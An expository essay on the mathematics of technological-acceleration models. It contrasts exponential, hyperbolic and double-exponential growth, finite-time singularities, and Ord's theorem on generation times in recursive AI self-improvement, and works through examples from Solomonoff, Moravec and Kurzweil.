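# Ramp or Singularity: The Shape of Growth Curves in Models of Technological Acceleration

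## Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and the ramp

Technological acceleration is a rise in the pace at which technology improves. Economists, demographers and AI researchers study it with simple growth models. Each model is a rule that relates how fast a quantity grows to its current size. The quantity might be the world's population, the output of an economy or the capability of AI systems. A larger population, for instance, has more inventors, whose inventions let the land feed still more people. The modeller can compute the whole future curve from the rule and a starting value.

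Depending on the growth rule, that curve either becomes infinite at a definite date or keeps getting steeper while staying finite at every date. Even the finite curve may become far too steep for any government or company to keep pace with. Which kind of curve does accelerating technology follow?

Hardly anyone who works with these models expects a literal infinity. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings of "technological singularity", with "accelerating change" separate from "infinite progress", and noted that few people, if any, found infinite progress plausible. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field believes in it. Modellers typically expect their equations to stop matching reality some time before the date at which they reach infinity. Whether a model reaches infinity at a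 finite date still matters, because a model that does needs stronger feedback and has most of its rise in a short final stretch.

### The shapes, and how they look on a graph

The *growth rate* of a quantity is its change per unit of time divided by its current size. An economy that goes from 100 to 110 in a year has a growth rate of 10% a year. The *doubling time* is how long the quantity takes to become twice as large.

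*Linear growth* adds the same amount every year, so it is a straight line on an ordinary graph. Its growth rate keeps falling because the same addition is a shrinking share of the total. On a logarithmic plot, equal distances up the axis stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. The steepness of a curve on this plot shows its growth rate, so linear growth appears as a curve that flattens over time.

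*Exponential growth* has a constant growth rate, so every doubling takes equally long. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the growth rate, or roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in per cent. Exponential growth curves upward on an ordinary graph and is a straight line on a logarithmic one.

*Super-exponential growth* eventually overtakes every exponential, however fast, so its growth rate must climb past every fixed level. If an economy's growth rate rises from 2% a year to 3% and then stays there, its logarithmic plot bends upward during the rise, but its growth is not super-exponential.

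Some super-exponential curves are finite at every date, while others have a *finite-time blow-up*, meaning that they exceed every finite level before a definite date, $t^*$. An exponential also exceeds every finite level eventually, but there is no date by which it has exceeded them all. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, distinguished between a quantity that exceeds any bound eventually and one that does so "before Christmas".

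The best-known blow-up is *hyperbolic growth*, in which the quantity varies as one over a power of the time left until $t^*$. On an ordinary graph it looks nearly flat for a long time and then nearly vertical. On a logarithmic plot it also bends upward, approaching a vertical line at $t^*$. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, recommends plotting the reciprocal of the quantity. The simplest hyperbola then becomes a straight line that falls to zero at $t^*$, while an exponential approaches zero but never reaches it.

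From here on, *ramp* means any steep, continuous rise that is finite at every date. It is not an established technical term. It covers exponentials, super-exponential curves without a singularity, and curves that at first seem headed for a singularity until some limit slows them.

A *jump* takes a quantity from one level to another, skipping the levels in between, so the curve has a gap on any kind of plot. A blow-up passes through every level, in less and less time. Whether a rise looks like a jump or a ramp can depend on how closely one looks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its own loudspeaker. Each trip round the loop takes about a tenth of a second, so the volume climbs a staircase, but the steps are so short that people often don't hear them. AI systems that help to build their successors would also climb in steps, which could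 last months or years. A long run of small steps is close enough to a ramp for most purposes, but a single step that accounts for most of the rise is a jump.

*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* includes an equation in which the growth rate becomes infinite at a critical date while the population stays finite. Mathematicians would still call that date a singularity, but it is not a blow-up in the sense used here, which requires the population itself to grow past every finite level.

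### The power-law equation

A great deal of this literature rests on one equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $A$ is the quantity (capability, technology, capital, population), $dA/dt$ is the speed at which it grows, and $k$ is a positive constant that scales that speed. The *feedback exponent* $r$ measures how strongly the size of $A$ affects its growth. Doubling $A$ multiplies the speed by $2^r$, so the speed stays the same if $r = 0$, doubles if $r = 1$, and quadruples if $r = 2$. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $kA^{r-1}$. As $A$ gets larger, this rate falls if $r$ is below 1, stays constant if $r$ equals 1, and rises if $r$ is above 1.

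To solve the equation, put everything that involves $A$ on one side and time on the other:

$$A^{-r}\,dA = k\,dt$$

Then add up both sides from the start, when $t = 0$ and $A = A_0$. If $r = 1$, the left side adds up to $\ln(A/A_0)$, and the result is the exponential:

$$A(t) = A_0 e^{kt}$$

For every other value of $r$ the sum gives

$$A(t) = \left[A_0^{\,1-r} + (1-r)kt\right]^{1/(1-r)}$$

If $r$ is below 1, then $1-r$ is positive, the bracket grows by the same amount each year, and $A$ grows as a power of time. $A$ grows with the square of time when $r$ is ½, linearly when $r$ is 0, and slower than linearly when $r$ is negative. All these curves keep rising forever, but any growing exponential eventually exceeds them.

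Now let $r$ be above 1. The sign of $1-r$ flips, and the solution is easier to read as a fraction:

$$A(t) = \frac{1}{\left[A_0^{\,1-r} - (r-1)kt\right]^{1/(r-1)}}$$

The bracket starts out positive and *shrinks* by the same amount each year, so at some definite date it reaches zero. As it does, $A$ passes every finite level. Setting the bracket to zero gives the blow-up date:

$$t^* = \frac{A_0^{\,1-r}}{k(r-1)}$$

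In terms of the time left, the solution is $A(t) = [k(r-1)(t^*-t)]^{-1/(r-1)}$, which is hyperbolic growth as defined above. The formula for $t^*$ also has a more convenient form. The growth rate at the start is $g_0 = kA_0^{\,r-1}$, so

$$t^* = \frac{1}{(r-1)\,g_0}$$

The wait until the singularity is one divided by the product of the current growth rate and $r - 1$. Anyone who accepts the equation can calculate the date from those two numbers alone.

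*On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) derives the same singularity date for a model of invention, $t_s = 1/(z\mu N_0^z)$, where $z$ is $r-1$ and $\mu$ is $k$. Growth is exponential when $z = 0$. A fit to United States patents after 1980 gave $z$ of about 1.14, so the feedback exponent $r$ is about 2.14. This is weak evidence about technology itself, because economic conditions and patent office practices also affect patent counts.

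Infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time if they shorten fast enough. In the equation, each doubling takes $2^{-(r-1)}$ times as long as the one before. With $r = 2$ that factor is one half, so if the first doubling takes 5 units of time, the total $5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + \dots$ never exceeds 10. With $r = 1$ the factor is one, so every doubling takes equally long and growth never reaches infinity in finite time. With $r$ below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

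Ord gives the general version of this sum, for any rule $dA/dt = f(A)$ under which $A$ always keeps growing. The time needed for a small gain $dA$ is $dA/f(A)$. Adding these times over all levels from $A_0$ to infinity gives $t^*$:

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If the total is finite, the curve blows up. If it is infinite, the curve never does.

### A worked example

Let $A_0 = 1$ and $k = 0.1$ per year. The initial growth rate is then 10% a year for every value of $r$, so all the curves start at the same point with the same slope.

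| $r$ | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Reaches 1,000 | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.90 | year 9,990 | never |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.56 | 2.10 | about year 612 | never |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.46 | about year 69 | never |
| 1.1 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.67 | 2.57 | about year 50 | year 100 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 10.00 | year 9.99 | year 10 |

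With $r = 1$ the curve doubles about every 6.9 years and takes 69 years to reach 1,000. With $r = 2$ the solution is $10/(10-t)$, which doubles at years 5, 7.5 and 8.75. It passes 1,000 less than four days before the blow-up at year 10, and a million about five minutes before it. With $r = 1.1$ the blow-up comes at year 100 and the approach is much more gradual, with the curve reaching 1,000 half a century earlier. A higher exponent therefore brings the blow-up closer and concentrates more of the rise just before it. With $r = 3$ the blow-up comes at year 5, and the curve passes 1,000 less than three minutes before it.

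The curves barely differ in the first two columns of values, though. After one year, all five are within about 1% of one another. After two years, the exponential and the $r = 2$ hyperbola, which becomes infinite eight years later, differ by about 2%, which is less than the thickness of the line on most graphs. The exponential and the $r = 1.1$ curve are even harder to tell apart, differing by only 5 or 6% after ten years.

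An exponential trend in present data is equally weak evidence for and against a blow-up. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) presents a blow-up model of AI and describes current exponential trends as fully consistent with it. That is correct, but the trends are also fully consistent with a plain exponential, which has no blow-up date.

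Doubling times are the natural measure to use instead, but they need care. For the $r = 2$ hyperbola, the doubling time is always half the time left. In Nielsen's example, which blows up around AD 2078, the doubling time falls from about 540 years in AD 1000 to about 40 years in AD 2000. He concludes that doubling times should be used only for exponentials. That seems too strict, since a shrinking doubling time is one of the clearest signs of acceleration. But he is right that projecting from a single, fixed doubling time assumes the growth is exponential before anyone has checked.

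### Why an exponential has no knee

On an ordinary graph, exponential growth appears to turn from slow to explosive at a particular point because of how the axes are scaled. Writers on technology sometimes call this point the "knee" of the curve.

Moving forward $s$ years along an exponential gives $e^{k(t+s)} = e^{ks}\,e^{kt}$, which is the original curve multiplied by a constant. Any two stretches of the same length therefore look the same once the vertical axis is rescaled, so years differ only in the height of the curve.

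The knee of an exponential curve, where the plotted line becomes steeper than 45 degrees, depends on where the chart ends. If the exponential from the worked example is plotted on a square chart from year 0 to year 50, with the top of the chart at the curve's final value, the knee falls at about year 34. If the chart instead runs to year 100, with the top again at the final value, the knee falls at about year 77, and the line looks flat at year 34, where it is at less than 0.2% of the chart's height. Someone who makes such a chart every few years will keep finding that the explosion began in the recent past. A logarithmic plot removes the effect because an exponential curve is a straight line on it.

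Hyperbolic growth gives the same illusion in a stronger form. Nielsen objects to theories that divide a hyperbolic history into a long stagnation and a later take-off, each with its own cause. If one over the quantity is plotted against time, the whole history is a straight line, with no point where a take-off could begin. Magnifying the apparent corner on an ordinary graph also shows that it is a gradual bend. This argument rules out only the take-off point, since a hyperbola does have one special date, $t^*$, which stays the same however the axes are scaled. An S-shaped curve with a ceiling also has a special point, the inflexion point where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, but an exponential has no special point of either kind.

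### Exponential growth as a knife-edge

In the power-law equation, growth is exponential only if $r$ is exactly 1, which economists call a *knife-edge* condition. If $r$ is 0.99, the growth rate gradually falls towards zero, and if $r$ is 1.01, the growing quantity becomes infinite in finite time.

Solow used this to attack a group of growth models from the 1980s in which output was proportional to capital, counted broadly to include skills and perhaps knowledge. If people save and invest a fixed share of output, such an economy grows exponentially for ever. This requires an exponent on capital of exactly 1, and Solow wrote that to believe in that "you would have to believe in the tooth fairy". Robert Lucas had already pointed out that his own model of this type could not sustain growth with slightly diminishing returns. Solow considered slightly increasing returns. He set the exponent at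 1.05, so that 20% more capital yields a little over 21% more output, a difference economists might not be able to detect in data. With a tenth of output saved and a capital stock about as large as a year's output, a country like France or Germany would reach infinite output in about 200 years.

As he said, his 200 years should not be taken as a forecast. His figures imply that the capital stock initially grows at 10% a year. At 3% a year, the same exponent puts the date more than 650 years away. The figures affect when the date falls, but any exponent above 1 produces one.

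Other economists turned the argument into a defence of the exponential. Sandberg quotes a 2007 paper which holds that, in any plausible history, knowledge must not become infinite at a finite future date and must not have been zero at a finite past date. An exponent above 1 fails the first condition. An exponent below 1 fails the second, so only $r = 1$ meets both. For example, the $r = 0.5$ curve in the worked example, run backwards, hits zero 20 years before the start. Sandberg replies that we should not require a highly simplified model to hold forever. A curve with a blow-up can describe the present and near future well and then stop applying. Because blow-ups appear so easily, he thought super-exponential growth deserved serious study, whereas Solow had distrusted the models that produced it for the same reason.

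Sandberg's argument is the stronger one, but it also somewhat weakens Solow's. If a model only has to hold for a limited time, an exponent near 1 is enough to produce a long, nearly exponential record. With an initial growth rate of 2% a year and $r = 1.01$, the blow-up date is 5,000 years away, and after a century the curve is only about 2% higher than a true exponential. Solow noted that pushing the date out to a million years would take an exponent too close to 1 for anyone to tell the difference. That objection is damning for a model of the next ten thousand years but matters little for a model of the next twenty.

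Ord points out a further weakness in the knife-edge argument, which assumes that growth takes the form $kA^r$ and that $r$ could have had any value. Economists chose that form largely because it is convenient. Within it, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time, so there seems to be nothing between exponential growth and infinity. But other rules are possible, such as growth in proportion to $A \log A$, which produces a curve that outruns every exponential and is still finite at every date.

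## Acceleration that never reaches infinity

Growth in proportion to $A \log A$ belongs to a family of curves that accelerate forever but remain finite at every date. In August 2026 Ord published *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, partly to draw attention to this family, which he thinks recent modellers have neglected. He studies recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. In smooth models, he finds that such curves exist but form only a small family. When he includes the time each round of improvement takes, he concludes that we should expect such curves.

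### The blow-up condition

Ord replaces $kA^r$ with an unspecified function $f$, so that $dA/dt = f(A)$. Growth is then super-exponential if $f(A)/A$ grows without bound as $A$ increases. The function must also be positive at every level from $A_0$ upwards, because $A$ would stop growing at any level where $f$ was zero.

The integral of $1/f(A)$ from $A_0$ to infinity gives the time $A$ takes to grow over that range. A blow-up requires this time to be finite, a requirement Ord calls the *blow-up condition*.

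The condition depends on $f$ at every level up to infinity. Suppose $f$ follows $A^2$ until $A$ reaches a million and rises only in proportion to $A$ after that. The curve is then hyperbolic up to a million and exponential beyond it, and nobody who measured only the early part could know that it would change. Small disturbances to $f$, such as an added constant or a slight fluctuation, usually don't affect whether the curve reaches infinity in finite time, provided $f$ stays positive.

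### Between exponential growth and a blow-up

Take $f(A) = A \log A$, with natural logarithms and a starting value above 1. The easiest way to solve it is to follow $\log A$ instead of $A$. The speed at which $\log A$ rises is the growth rate of $A$, and under this rule that growth rate is $\log A$. So $\log A$ grows in proportion to itself, which makes it an exponential, and $A$ is the exponential of an exponential:

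$$\log A(t) = e^{t}\log A_0, \qquad A(t) = A_0^{\,e^{t}}$$

This is *double-exponential growth*. Its growth rate grows exponentially, so it overtakes every exponential, yet the formula gives a finite value at every $t$. The blow-up condition also rules out infinite growth in finite time, because the integral of $1/(A \log A)$ is $\log\log A$, which grows without bound. It does so very slowly, reaching only about 5.4 when $A$ is $10^{100}$.

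Squaring the logarithm gives $f(A) = A(\log A)^2$. The growth rate of $A$ is then $(\log A)^2$, so $\log A$ follows the power-law equation with a feedback exponent of 2. Its solution is a hyperbola, so $\log A$ and $A$ both become infinite at $t^* = 1/\log A_0$. Any power of the logarithm above 1, even 1.01, also makes $A$ infinite in finite time.

The same method works with the logarithm of the logarithm. According to Ord, $A \log A \log\log A$ gives a triple exponential, one more nested logarithm gives a quadruple exponential, and so on without end. All of these curves are finite at every date, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 makes the curve reach infinity at a finite date.

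The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached this border more than twenty years earlier. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) used symbolic mathematics software to solve a series of growth rules. He replaced $\log x$ with $1 + \log x$ so that the curve could start from 1. The rule $x(1+\log x)$ gave $\exp(e^t - 1)$, a double exponential, and $x(1+\log x)^2$ gave $\exp(t/(1-t))$, which is infinite at $t = 1$.

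His versions fit the worked example from earlier, in which every curve starts at 1 with a growth rate of 10% a year:

| Growth rule $f(A)$, per year | Reaches 1,000 | Reaches a million | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1\,A$ | year 69 | year 138 | never |
| $0.1\,A(1+\log A)$ | year 20.7 | year 27 | never |
| $0.1\,A^{1.1}$ | year 49.9 | year 74.9 | year 100 |
| $0.1\,A(1+\log A)^2$ | year 8.7 | year 9.3 | year 10 |
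| $0.1\,A^2$ | year 9.99 | five minutes before year 10 | year 10 |

A curve that never reaches infinity can grow much faster than one that does. The double exponential passes a million in year 27, when the $r = 1.1$ curve is still at about 23. The $r = 1.1$ curve overtakes it only within the last $10^{-900}$ of a second before year 100. Ord adds that faster progress could be dangerous even if the curve kept its shape. If AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

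The last two rows show that a blow-up doesn't have to be hyperbolic either. Both curves become infinite in year 10, but the one with the squared logarithm passes 1,000 more than a year before that, while the hyperbola passes it only days before. Under the rule $f(A) = e^A$, the curve stays low until even closer to the blow-up. Starting from 0, its solution is $-\log(1-t)$, which is still below 14 when a millionth of a unit of time remains. The futurist Ray Kurzweil works through a rule of this type in the *SingularityisNear Appendix*, where he describes slow logarithmic growth followed by an explosion.

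For research to follow $A \log A$, the two factors would have to come from different sources. Ord's example is a population of $A$ AI researchers in which each one's contribution is proportional to $\log A$, because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. Kurzweil made a similar case in a discussion with Moravec and the writer Vernor Vinge, which Sandberg quotes. He argued that doubling the number of internet users doubles the number of people served, but the internet's value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of their number. He also liked this rule because it avoids infinite knowledge, which he could not see coming from a finite world. This second reason is weak, because a model that reaches infinity at a finite date can stop applying before that date.

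Ord calls this zone narrow. If researchers duplicate one another's work even slightly, or ideas get slightly harder to find, the exponent on $A$ drops below 1 and growth is no longer super-exponential in the long run. Even so, with $A^{0.99}\log A$, the growth rate keeps rising until $A$ is above $10^{43}$. Over any range that matters in practice, a process just outside the zone behaves much like one inside it.

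Something outside the feedback loop can also accelerate growth. In another of Kurzweil's models, knowledge grows in proportion to both itself and the resources available for computation, which he assumes grow exponentially regardless of knowledge. Knowledge then follows a double exponential. Sandberg asks why more knowledge would not also increase the resources, and says that any such feedback would bring back the blow-up. He is right if resources rise as a power of knowledge, but if they rise only with its logarithm, knowledge again grows in proportion to $A \log A$ and the curve stays finite.

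### Feedback that arrives in steps

A differential equation assumes that every gain starts to speed up further gains at once. In practice a better AI system contributes to research only after people, or other AI systems, have designed it, trained it and put it to work. Ord therefore turns to a rule that moves in steps:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

Here $n$ counts the completed rounds of the feedback loop.

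Take $f(A) = A^2$ and start from 1. The differential equation has the solution $1/(1-t)$, which is infinite at time 1. The stepwise rule, with one step per unit of time, gives

$$1,\quad 2,\quad 6,\quad 42,\quad 1806,\quad 3{,}263{,}442,\ \dots$$

At time 1, when the smooth curve is infinite, the stepwise curve has reached only 2. Once the numbers are large, each is roughly the square of the one before, so the number of digits about doubles with every step, which is double-exponential growth. After ten steps the number has 209 digits. It always remains finite, because only finitely many steps happen before any given time and each adds a finite amount. Even $f(A) = e^A$ produces only a tower of exponentials that gains one level with each step.

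If every step takes equally long, any $f$ that grows faster than in proportion to $A$ therefore gives super-exponential growth without a blow-up. In the smooth model, this required a special function.

Compounding more often speeds up exponential growth only slightly, but growth at a rate of $A^2$ reaches infinity only if it compounds infinitely many times in a finite period. A bank that pays 100% interest once a year turns 1 into 2. If it pays 10% ten times a year, it turns 1 into 2.59, and if it compounds continuously, into 2.72. If the annual interest is instead $A^2$, where $A$ is the current balance, one payment still gives 2, but ten payments of $A^2/10$ give 6.13, and continuous compounding gives infinity by the end of the year.

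### The theorem about generation times

Rounds can take different amounts of time. Ord calls the duration of the $n$th round its *generation time*, $T_n$. He borrowed the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time from one birth, infection or fission to the ones it causes. The first $n$ rounds take $t_n = T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_n$.

His theorem is that $A$ has a singularity if and only if two things are true:

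- the generation times have a finite sum, $t_\infty = T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots$
- $A_n$ grows without bound as the rounds go on

Suppose the generation times have a finite sum and $A_n$ grows without bound. For any level, some round takes $A$ past it, and that round ends before $t_\infty$ because more rounds are still to come. $A$ therefore grows without bound as time approaches $t_\infty$. If the generation times instead have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and finitely many finite gains leave $A$ finite. If the sum is finite but $A_n$ is bounded, $A$ stays below the same bound even though infinitely many rounds happen before $t_\infty$.

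Ord calls the requirement that generation times have a finite sum the *Zeno condition*, after the philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many parts. Times that shrink as $1/n$ fail it, because $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, while times that shrink as $1/n^{1.01}$ meet it. The exact boundary depends on the same nested logarithms as before. Times that shrink as $1/(n \log n)$ still fail the condition, but times that shrink as $1/(n(\log n)^2)$ meet it.

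A curve must meet both requirements to become infinite, however far it exceeds one of them. Ord shows this with two extreme cases. In the first, each round multiplies $A$ by $2^A$ while the generation time shrinks as $1/n$. Starting from 1, $A$ grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits. If the first round takes one year, those four rounds take about two years and one month, but the curve never becomes infinite. In the second case, the $n$th round adds only $1/n$ to $A$, while the generation time shrinks as $1/n^{1.01}$. If the first round again takes one year, the curve becomes infinite after about 101 years. If $A$ starts at 0, it is still only about 460 one year before that.

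Slope is rise divided by run, so a growth curve can steepen because the rises get bigger or because the runs get shorter. A differential equation doesn't distinguish between the two. In the stepwise model, growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the runs get shorter, and the rises don't have to grow.

### Why a shrinking doubling time is not enough

The doubling time combines the length of a round with the gain from it:

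$$D_n = \frac{T_n}{\log_2(A_n/A_{n-1})}$$

A round that takes one second and doubles $A$ has the same doubling time as a round that takes two seconds and quadruples it. Doubling time and generation time can differ greatly. The forum post *Why AI may not foom* quotes a comparison between AI and a nuclear pile in which each fission causes 1.0006 further fissions on average. At that rate, activity takes about 1,156 generations to double. The post criticizes the comparison for giving little insight into how quickly an AI might improve itself.

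Suppose each step in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1806, 3,263,442 takes exactly one year. The doubling time falls from 12 months in the first year to 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months in the next four. It is heading toward zero, but the sequence never reaches infinity in finite time, because each step takes a full year no matter how many doublings it contains.

The durations of successive doublings can also show whether growth blows up, provided one adds them all up, so Ord's conclusion that only generation time can set the threshold is slightly too strong. In double-exponential growth, the hundredth doubling takes about a hundredth as long as the first, and the thousandth about a thousandth. The sum of these durations is infinite, so doubling times that approach zero don't by themselves imply a blow-up. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, and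 the sum is finite.

A practical advantage of generation times is that companies can observe them directly. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report them, especially for initial training on large amounts of data and later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

The oldest model of this kind that Ord discusses comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals, a version of Moore's law. Suppose that AI systems take over the research behind those doublings. Each time computing speed doubles, the digital researchers also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third half a year, and the total is

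$$2 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 4$$

Computing speed in the model becomes infinite in year 4. The generation times add up to a finite total and speed grows without bound, so the model passes both of Ord's tests.

The model's assumptions quickly become absurd. After ten doublings, the researchers have about 17 hours to design, manufacture and install the next generation of chips, and after twenty they have one minute. Even before that, the model leaves out the increasing labour and capital that Moore's law has needed to keep going.

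Solomonoff's formal model is a little different from this simple version. As Sandberg describes it, the research community $C$ consists of a constant number of humans plus a growing number of AI systems. The community grows at the speed $Rx$, where $R$ is the rate of spending on AI and $x$ is the computing power that a dollar buys. The growth rate of $x$ is in turn proportional to $C$. With both quantities set to 1 at the start, the pair of equations reduces to one:

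$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \frac{a}{2}(C^2 - 1) + R$$

The constant $a$ sets the initial doubling time of $x$, here four years. Once $C$ is large, the squared term dominates and the community grows hyperbolically, reaching infinity after about 4½ years with $R = 1$, 11 years with $R = 0.1$, and roughly 21½ years with $R = 0.01$. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the time to infinity less than five times as long, but does not prevent the community from reaching it. The model counts these years from when machines reach roughly human ability at research.

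*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) first assumes that every addition to "world knowledge" $W$ multiplies computer speed, so that speed is $e^W$. If humans add to $W$ at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the work instead, $W$ grows at a rate of $e^W$ and reaches infinity in finite time. Sandberg reports that adding human effort to the computers' effort gives a curve that is nearly straight for a long time but also reaches infinity in finite time.

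Moravec came to think that exponential speed-ups were far too optimistic and looked for the weakest speed-up that would still fit infinitely many generations of machines into a finite time. Suppose that each generation needs the same amount of machine work to design, and that the first takes 2 years. If the $n$th generation runs $n$ times as fast as the first, the design times are 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. A million generations then take about 29 years, and infinitely many never fit into a finite time. If the $n$th generation is $n^2$ times as fast, the design times are 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and infinitely many generations fit into 3.3 years. Ord credits Moravec with finding the exact border between the two cases, which is again $n \log n \log\log n \dots$. Machine speed therefore needs to grow only modestly, as long as design time keeps falling in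 proportion.

### Growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%

Suppose that some measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Anyone used to power-law models would conclude that it is heading for a singularity, because in those models a rising growth rate always ends in one. Ord continues the pattern instead. If the growth rate rises by ten percentage points a month, it is $0.1t$ at month $t$. That is also the speed at which $\log A$ rises, so $\log A = 0.05t^2$ and

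$$A(t) = e^{0.05t^2}$$

The growth rate rises without bound, but $A$ is finite at every date. For this curve, $f$ is $A\sqrt{0.2\log A}$, which is even weaker feedback than $A \log A$.

The formula is only rough for growth in whole months, because it treats $0.1t$ as the instantaneous rate. Multiplying $1.1 \times 1.2 \times 1.3 \dots$ gives about 310 after a year, while the formula gives about 1,340. But both eventually outgrow every exponential and remain finite at any given time.

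A hyperbola with a feedback exponent of 2 that becomes infinite at month 10 has a growth rate of one divided by the time left. Like Ord's example, it starts at 10% a month, but it then goes to 11%, 12.5%, 14% and 17%, and doesn't reach 20% until month 5. For the first few months, the hyperbola accelerates much less than Ord's example, even though Ord's stays finite. But the increases in the hyperbola's growth rate get larger and larger, while those in Ord's example are always ten points.

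### Is finite acceleration the default?

Super-exponential growth always leads to a singularity in a smooth power-law model, but never does in a stepwise model with a constant generation time. Ord concludes from this that super-exponential growth without a singularity "is the default".

The word covers two assumptions. The first is that each round's gain keeps growing faster than in proportion to $A$. If the gain is only proportional and the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, growth settles into a plain exponential, which Ord finds quite plausible. The second is that generation times do not fall towards zero fast enough to produce a singularity. Ord supports this with a judgement about engineering, as he thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the time for a full round arbitrarily close to zero. Neither assumption follows just from the fact that progress comes in steps.

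The closest thing to a published reply, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), supports this last point. It cites Ord's work on the time between rounds and models software progress as a series of separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies the quality of the software, and the average wait for the next one gets shorter as quality rises. The outcome depends on the returns ratio, which compares the returns to research effort with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The paper proves that quality is certain to reach infinity in a finite time if this ratio is above 1, and never does so otherwise. The smooth version of the equation has the same threshold.

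Steps delay the blow-up in their model. With the parameters they chose for illustration, the smooth equation becomes infinite after 16.7 months. By their formulas, the stepped version takes about 19 months on average if every improvement doubles quality and about 25 months if every improvement multiplies it by ten. The authors stress that these are not forecasts, but they show how little the steps matter if better software always means shorter waits.

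This agrees with Ord's theorem, since the shrinking waits have a finite sum. The disagreement is over what the waits represent. In the random model, an improvement starts to speed up research as soon as it arrives. Li and colleagues also studied improvements that take a fixed time to deploy. Any such delay, however short, replaces the blow-up with double-exponential growth, in which the logarithm of quality is eventually multiplied by the returns ratio once per delay. With their illustrative ratio of 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every two delays.

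A smooth equation with a delay shows why, and Ord offers one as an alternative to his staircase:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f\big(A(t-T)\big)$$

Over any stretch of time no longer than $T$, the right-hand side depends only on values that $A$ had before the stretch began. Those values are finite, so $A$ gains a finite amount, and the next stretch also starts from a finite level. The curve therefore never reaches infinity, even though it has no steps. So Ord's result depends on the time an improvement needs to produce further improvements, and the staircase is only one way to represent that time.

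The same reasoning applies to overlapping loops. If twelve teams start a month apart, and each takes a year to build a new AI system using the best one available when it starts, a new system appears every month and the staircase looks almost smooth. But each system still draws only on systems that existed a year earlier. Adding teams can speed up progress, and adding enough of them can bring the gap between releases close to zero, but each generation still takes a year. Mistaking the month between releases for the generation time would make the loop seem twelve times as fast as it is.

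Overlap would matter if some of the loops had no minimum length. The loops in AI research vary widely in length. Ord estimates that developing a new kind of chip-making machine takes decades and finding a better method for the main training run takes months, while an agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. A fast loop could produce a blow-up without the slow ones, but only if its gains never ran out. Ord doubts that they would last, because an agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold while the model inside stays the same will soon have little left to improve. That seems right for scaffolds, but it is less obvious for a mixture of many quick software loops, each of which opens up new improvements for the others, and his argument does not rule out a blow-up in that case.

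Even with a firm minimum, very short loops would bring the finite curve close to the infinite one. The hyperbola from the worked example starts at 1 with growth of 10% a year and becomes infinite in year 10. A process with the same feedback but a fixed generation time stays near this curve until about one generation time is left, when the hyperbola's growth within a single round becomes large. The two curves separate when the hyperbola is at about 10 if rounds last a year, about 120 if they last a month, and more than 3,000 if they last a day. The finite curve does not slow down after that. In the version of $A^2$ with steps of a tenth, it is at 6 when the smooth curve becomes infinite, and six steps later it has passed 26 million.

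## Limits that turn a blow-up into a ramp

A curve stays finite at every date if the feedback loop has a minimum length. A cap on how high the quantity can go or how fast it can rise has the same effect. Some critics think blow-up models don't deserve this kind of repair, because they consider any equation that ends in infinity wrong.

### The argument from impossibility

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

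1. The model makes a real quantity, such as population or knowledge, infinite at a definite date.
2. No real quantity can become infinite.
3. A model that implies something impossible is false.
4. Therefore the model is false.

Economists have used this reasoning to choose their equations. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen did so in their 2007 paper defending exponential growth. Sandberg quotes them as following Solow "in maintaining that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible". They had already amended their model in an earlier paper to exclude super-exponential growth. Sandberg's impression is that published growth models usually avoid explosive growth because economists choose equations that can't produce it.

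The first premise follows mathematically when the feedback exponent is above 1. The second is true of people, money and machines, but Ord points out that it depends on what one measures. For example, the mean time between a machine's failures becomes infinite, without paradox, if the machine stops failing.

The third premise is the weak one. The conclusion follows if a "false" model is one that fails at some date, but not if it is one that is useless at every date. Even when the conclusion follows, it doesn't matter much, because an equation can be badly wrong about 2060 and still be right about 2030.

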